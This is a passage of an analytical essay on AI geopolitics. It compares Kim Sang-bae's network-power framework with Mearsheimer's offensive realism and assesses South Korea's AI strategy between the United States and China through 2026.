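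Much of the AI rivalry in Kim's own slides did not follow this sequence. Governments decided early that AI was strategic, then looked at particular products with that in mind. China published its national plan in 2017 and the United States followed in 2019, well before most people had used a chatbot. The United States also restricted AI chips without waiting for a long series of small accidents. The sequence describes deepfakes or leaks of personal data better than competition over chips, and Kim's account would be clearer if he separated the two.

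### Open models and export controls after the lecture

Kim gave the lecture in December 2024, so this comparison with later events is not his. Within weeks, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model. Yoon Dae-yeob (2025), in *미중 AI 경쟁과 나머지 세계의 지정학* ("US-China AI Competition and the Geopolitics of the Rest of the World"), says it cost 5 per cent as much as American models. Yoon, a visiting researcher at a Seoul National University centre that Kim has directed, argues that the outcome of the AI contest depends on which models other countries adopt. These countries supply users and data, and many like a model they can afford and modify.

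By late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese. This supports Kim's point that containment can backfire, since China developed strong models of its own under sanctions. It fits less well with his description of openness as an American advantage and with the closed camps described in the SPRi article, because China gained ground by making its models available to everyone, including Americans.

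Yoon expects countries that adopt a model to become dependent in other ways too, because they may also end up with its supplier's chips, cloud services and rules. That seems more likely with an app or an online service than with a downloaded model. A company in Seoul that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, and it can keep using that version if relations worsen.

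In the lecture, Kim also discussed export controls on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a matter for the US Commerce Department in the context of keeping technology from China. In June 2026, however, the department used export controls against an American company, forcing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July. In October 2026, the legal and national security publication Lawfare described the system that had developed by then as de facto licensing.

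Kim predicted that in Trump's second term the United States would be hard on China and soft on its own large technology companies. The Anthropic case contradicts the prediction about technology companies. It also weakens the contrast between his two models, in which strict control of domestic companies was characteristic of China. His broader claim that platform companies depend on their home state holds up much better, but the dependence looks less mutual when the government can take a company's best products off the market for almost three weeks.

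## How Kim differs from realists, and what he advises South Korea

Realists explain world politics mainly by how much power each state has. Kim agrees with them more than his vocabulary suggests. He disagrees with them most about what power is, and much of his advice to South Korea depends on that disagreement.

### The realist account

The best-known realist forecast about China is in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, a chapter the American political scientist John Mearsheimer added to his main book in 2014. He makes five assumptions: states are the key actors and have no authority above them, a condition realists call anarchy; all states have some ability to attack others; they can never be certain what other states intend; survival is their most important goal; and they are reasonably good at planning for it.

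Mearsheimer concludes that a state with nobody to call for help is safest when it is much stronger than its neighbours. It can at most dominate its own region, as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, because it is hard to send armies across oceans and keep them there. It will then try to stop any other great power from dominating another region. If China's economy keeps growing, he expects China to seek dominance in Asia and the United States to go to great lengths to prevent it. He lists South Korea among the neighbours that will join the American side.

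This theory is known as offensive realism. Mearsheimer sees considerable potential for war, but he thinks China is already large enough not to need conquest and will more likely become so strong that it can tell its neighbours what they may do. Critics sometimes make the theory sound cruder than it is. *Addressing the China Challenge*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, says that according to the theory China must and should go to war to achieve its goals.

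Technology has a small part in Mearsheimer's theory. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), he calls population and wealth the main building blocks of military power, so AI would matter to the extent that it made a country richer or its forces stronger. *The Technological Pivot of History*, published by the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, gives technology a much larger role. It updates Mackinder by making command of new technology, alongside land, the basis of world power. In this account, though, states still compete for places in one hierarchy, and the digital divide leaves some behind.

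### Network power and the five shifts

In his December 2024 lecture, Kim connects AI with five shifts in world politics:

- Power moves from resources to networks.
- Security moves from traditional threats to emerging ones.
- The nation-state becomes a network state (네트워크 국가).
- The American era gives way to a new one.
- The international order becomes a "post-international" order.

He puts a question mark after the fourth, and another after the suggestion that all this leads beyond the modern international order.

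The first shift, from resource power to network power, matters most for the comparison with realism. Resource power comes from what a state has, such as soldiers, money or factories, while network power (네트워크 권력) comes from its position among other states and how much they depend on it. Kim follows dominance in software from Windows and Intel through Google's search algorithm and phone operating systems to AI, where he asks whether Nvidia's processors are taking Intel's old place. In each case, other companies had to work with something the leader controlled. Such dependence is much harder to count than capabilities, which Mearsheimer says are reasonably easy to measure because they are largely objects that people can see and count.

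Kim notes that in 2021 about 10 per cent of the users of GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share code, were Chinese. A government thinking about resources might want to expel them because they learn from American work. But they also contribute code and help keep an American site at the centre of the world's programming, so the United States would lose some network power by expelling them.

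Kim and Mearsheimer disagree less about who acts in international politics. Kim's network state works through companies, other governments and international bodies instead of relying on its own bureaucracy. Realists acknowledge these partners but usually treat them as instruments of the state. Kim comes close to this view when he describes platform companies as increasingly doing what their governments want.

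Kim and the realists differ more over where the contest takes place. Mearsheimer divides the world into regions separated by water. Kim adds cyberspace, outer space and people's minds. Some military thinkers now treat the mind as a battlefield, where the aim is to disrupt how an opponent thinks. Oceans are Mearsheimer's main reason why no country can dominate the whole world, but that reason does not apply to software because oceans do not stop platforms. Governments can still block foreign services, as China does, but that barrier is political and they can remove it.

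Mearsheimer expects the ranking of the strongest states to change while anarchy continues, so a powerful China would behave much as the United States did. Kim leaves open whether the US-China contest will repeat earlier struggles that ended in world wars or take a new form.

Kim accepts a good deal of realism. To compare American and Chinese technology, he suggests counting ordinary resources: research spending, researchers, scientific papers and patents. He places AI in a series of industries over which great powers have competed, from electrical engineering and cars to space and nuclear technology. He also calls the conflict between Russia and an expanding NATO a traditional geopolitical conflict. Above all, he agrees that rivalry between states has returned, and he revised his own work on networks because of it.

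### Why Washington might restrict a Chinese AI model

Kim mentions the American restrictions on Chinese language models only in passing, and Mearsheimer's chapter, which is about the long term, does not discuss such models. The predictions below therefore extend each man's reasoning to a case he did not analyze.

Kim and realists would both expect Washington to restrict some Chinese AI and press its allies to follow, and Beijing to rely more on its own technology in response. Both accounts also fit another measure on Kim's list, a ban on Chinese companies using American cloud services. The ban alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is better, since a realist would say it keeps computing power from a rival, while Kim could say it exploits the United States' position as a supplier.

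Kim and the realists would differ over a Chinese model that anyone can download for free. Such a model earns its maker little, and American companies can use it to improve their products. A realist would see little reason for alarm unless it also strengthened China's economy or armed forces. Kim's idea of network power suggests that American officials would worry anyway if enough developers built on it, because its maker could gain some of the influence that Microsoft once had. Kim's prediction would be more accurate than the realist one if Washington restricted harmless free models because they were popular, and less accurate if it mainly restricted models with military uses.

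The accounts also differ on when a restriction is likely to end. China's overall power changes slowly, so a realist would expect the United States to keep its restrictions for as long as China is catching up. Kim focuses on how officials construct threats, so in his account a restriction could end sooner, once officials stop describing a product as dangerous. TikTok's return to American government devices after its sale fits Kim's account better, since China had not become weaker. But a realist could answer that the sale had put a valuable business mostly into non-Chinese hands. Too much changed at once for the TikTok case to show which account is right.

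### Techno-statecraft and weaponised interdependence

Other scholars have also moved beyond military power, so Kim's approach is not necessarily new just because it includes things Mearsheimer leaves out. Some study techno-statecraft, meaning a government's efforts to promote advanced technology, keep it from rivals, use it in foreign policy and shape technical standards. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the theory of weaponised interdependence. They argue that a state with authority over a central point in a network, such as a payment system, can use it to watch others or cut them off.

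Techno-statecraft starts with a government and the tools it can use. Kim also asks whether the state itself is changing as it comes to depend on companies and networks, and how officials decide that a technology is a threat. Weaponised interdependence is harder to distinguish from his work, because Farrell and Newman had already explained how a position in a network gives power over others. Kim adds an account of how small incidents grow into disputes between states, and he pays more attention to countries that, like South Korea, control few central points in a network. South Korea can't cut many countries off from anything, so it needs another way to benefit from its position.

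### Kim's advice to South Korea

Kim treats South Korea as a middle power, a state with real influence but less than a great power has. In the lecture, he gives the country three diplomatic tasks.

Kim advises South Korea to act as a broker between closed AI companies such as Google and open ones such as Alibaba. Korean companies, he suggests, should look for gaps between these camps and build a platform for applied AI. He also wants South Korea to build solidarity between rich and developing countries, for example through AI models for less widely spoken languages. Many governments want their own AI but cannot afford to build it, a problem South Korea has faced itself. Finally, Kim says the country should help bridge Western and non-Western norms by offering a model that balances regulation with innovation, and by hosting international meetings. He would like those meetings to cover "AI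 peace" as well as AI security.

These tasks correspond to three ways of gaining influence in a network without owning its centre: standing between others, bringing many of them together and helping to write the rules. But they do not fit easily with the SPRi article, in which Kim tied South Korea's search for "niches" and "solidarity" to a more cooperative period, because he recommends both again in the lecture. A broker can be valuable when two camps barely talk, but only if each lets it deal with the other, and Kim would need to explain why they would.

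Kim thinks diplomacy needs domestic strength to work. In the lecture he ranks South Korea sixth in the world in AI technology and in the top ten for talent, but says it uses AI very little and loses too many experts abroad. He is proud of its record of digital independence, including its own search engine, social networks and chip industry. (He also says it is the only country with a word processor in its own language other than Microsoft Word, but Japan has Ichitaro and China has WPS.) Even so, he warns that AI is a "game of scale" and that a country's own models and platforms are not enough.

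In 2026, Kim and Shin Seung-hyu turned this advice into a more general theory in *디지털 국가책략의 개념화* ("Conceptualising Digital Statecraft"). They define statecraft as including both government at home and strategy abroad. Ordinary national strategy, in their view, is "transactional", while statecraft is "transformative" because it tries to shape the order that is coming. Digital statecraft (디지털 국가책략) has three parts:

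- Reading the times (독시) means understanding how the age is changing.
- Self-strengthening (자강) means building up the state's own capabilities.
- The third part, 용세, is "harnessing power" in the English abstract, but 세 can also mean the momentum or advantage in a situation. They explain it as making strategic use of networks of relationships.

For South Korea, this means working out the geopolitics of the AI age, expanding its own AI capabilities and finding a better position between the United States and China. The last two tasks depend on the first, since a government that expected an open world would spend less on domestic models than one that expected closed camps. The theory would be easier to use if Kim and Shin also explained how a government could tell that it had misjudged the geopolitics.

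### Korean policy in 2026

South Korea is following the advice on self-strengthening most closely. In July 2025, the government started a project to develop Korean foundation models by 2027. These are the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products rely. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes a "dual full-stack" strategy, in which the country tries to build every layer of AI at home, from chips and data centres to services, while working within the American-led system abroad. The government concentrates on autonomy, while companies concentrate on partnerships with American firms. One obstacle is electricity, since more than half of the national power company's planned grid projects are behind schedule.

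The project also showed a conflict between Kim's advice to be independent and his advice to act as a broker between closed and open systems. The rules required companies to design and train their models from scratch. Naver, which had led the Korean debate on domestic AI, was eliminated because it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model to process images. A broker might well combine a Chinese open component with Korean work, and borrowing a good component is often a sensible way for a smaller country to save money. The rules treated it as a failure to be independent.

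Brokerage has also become riskier since the lecture, because the best open models are now Chinese. Korean companies that try to mediate between open and closed AI increasingly end up between China and the United States.

The South Korean government has mostly sided with the United States. In October 2025, the two countries signed a memorandum on cooperation across AI hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 advanced processors by 2030, while Samsung and SK Hynix supply Nvidia with the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Draudt-Véjares and Lee say that Seoul wants to gain leverage from this alignment, because American companies would struggle to replace Korean suppliers. They also warn that South Korea could be locked into American systems, or left without a reliable partner if the United States withdrew from the region.

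Mearsheimer's prediction about South Korea seems right here, although he made the same prediction about Russia, which has moved closer to China. Kim's concept of network power helps explain why a smaller ally can bargain at all. But South Korea's position depends on factories that make a scarce product, which is resource power. The American company Micron is trying to catch up. Kim's distinction between resources and networks is useful for analysis, but a country that loses its lead in manufacturing can also lose its place in a network.

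*Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests also judging this position by whether Korean firms can move from exporting excellent products to holding "control points" such as standards, certification systems and platforms. Kim's early work on Microsoft and Intel leads to the same question. South Korea's memory chips go into processors that Nvidia designs, so in this market the country is closer to the computer makers of the 1990s than to Microsoft.

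Other writers still see room for independence. In *South Korea Positions Itself as a Global Third Force*, Kim Yongjune (2026) told the Shanghai Forum that South Korea could avoid direct involvement in the US-China contest and work with the Global South. This is close to Kim Sang-bae's advice on solidarity, but it describes an ambition more than South Korea's current policy, which includes the agreement with Washington.

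*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) counts South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", countries with technical capacity and strategic flexibility. It defines the broker's job more specifically than Kim does. Even specialists cannot fully explain how advanced AI systems reach their results, so governments have to rely more on certification, audits and disclosure. A middle power could gain influence by providing these services to countries that do not trust each other. This seems more realistic than mediating between Google and Alibaba, which can deal with each other directly.

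South Korea has some of what it would need for this role. Its AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, supports the industry while requiring safety measures for high-risk AI and more transparency, a balance similar to the one Kim recommends. In February 2026, The Korea Times published an argument that South Korea and other middle powers could bring governments together on AI because they would not seem to be pursuing hegemony and the United States and China were deadlocked. China may find this argument less convincing the more closely South Korea's AI industry aligns with the United States.

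### Whether any outcome could count against the framework

Complex geopolitics can seem to explain any outcome. If Washington bans a Chinese AI model, Kim can point to great-power rivalry. If it allows the model, he can point to the companies that depend on it. If it bans the model and later lifts the ban, he can point to a change in how officials talk about the threat.

Historical evidence can count against Mearsheimer's theory more easily than against Kim's, because Mearsheimer's implies that some outcomes are unlikely. *Offensive Realism and the Rise of China*, published by E-International Relations, cites research by Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino, who found that one great power rarely overtakes another, and that wars usually cause such shifts rather than result from them. Mearsheimer says the limits of social science theory are the best reason to doubt his forecast.

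Kim can reply that complex geopolitics is a way of choosing questions, and that a method does not have to predict anything. This is a fair defence, but if the approach rules nothing out, he cannot say that a case confirms it or that it explains the case better than realism does. Bode, in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, also finds that research on AI in international relations centres on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, so a new framework has to show what work on these themes misses.

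A better reply would be to test each part of Kim's approach separately and say in advance what would count against it. The prediction about free Chinese models is one such test. Another is the prediction that countries whose networks already depend on Chinese equipment should be slower to join American bans than equally close US allies without that dependence. If dependence made no difference, that would be evidence against network power, even if the rest of Kim's approach held up.

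### Whether it is still about the state

In his survey of Korean geopolitics, Lee Seung-ook complains that some researchers borrow critical geopolitics only superficially and return to classical geopolitics in their conclusions. He found 416 articles since 2002 in the national citation index with "geopolitics" as a keyword. *National Strategy* (국가전략) published the most, with twelve, and several other journals on his list also had "strategy" in their titles. Lee is criticizing the whole field and does not name Kim. But Kim published his longer 2023 article on platforms in *National Strategy*, so it is reasonable to ask whether the criticism applies to him too.

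Hackers, companies and software all appear in Kim's work, but his advice is about how the South Korean state should use or respond to them. Lee would like to see more studies of everyday life, such as those on North Korean refugees in London and Korean survivors of the atomic bombs. Similar research on AI might follow engineers who can't change jobs because of export controls, or people whose faces a surveillance company used to train its software.

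In Kim's defence, a study of statecraft has to be about states, and South Korea's government must make decisions about chips and models with or without scholars' advice. Kim also avoids a fault that Lee finds in mainstream Korean thinking, treating the American alliance as fixed and building every strategy around it. He asks what position South Korea should take between the two powers and proposes a role for it with each.

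Kim says less about who inside South Korea would gain from that position. A Korean model trained on local data could make the country less dependent on foreign companies and still leave the people who supplied the data with no say in how the government or Naver used it.
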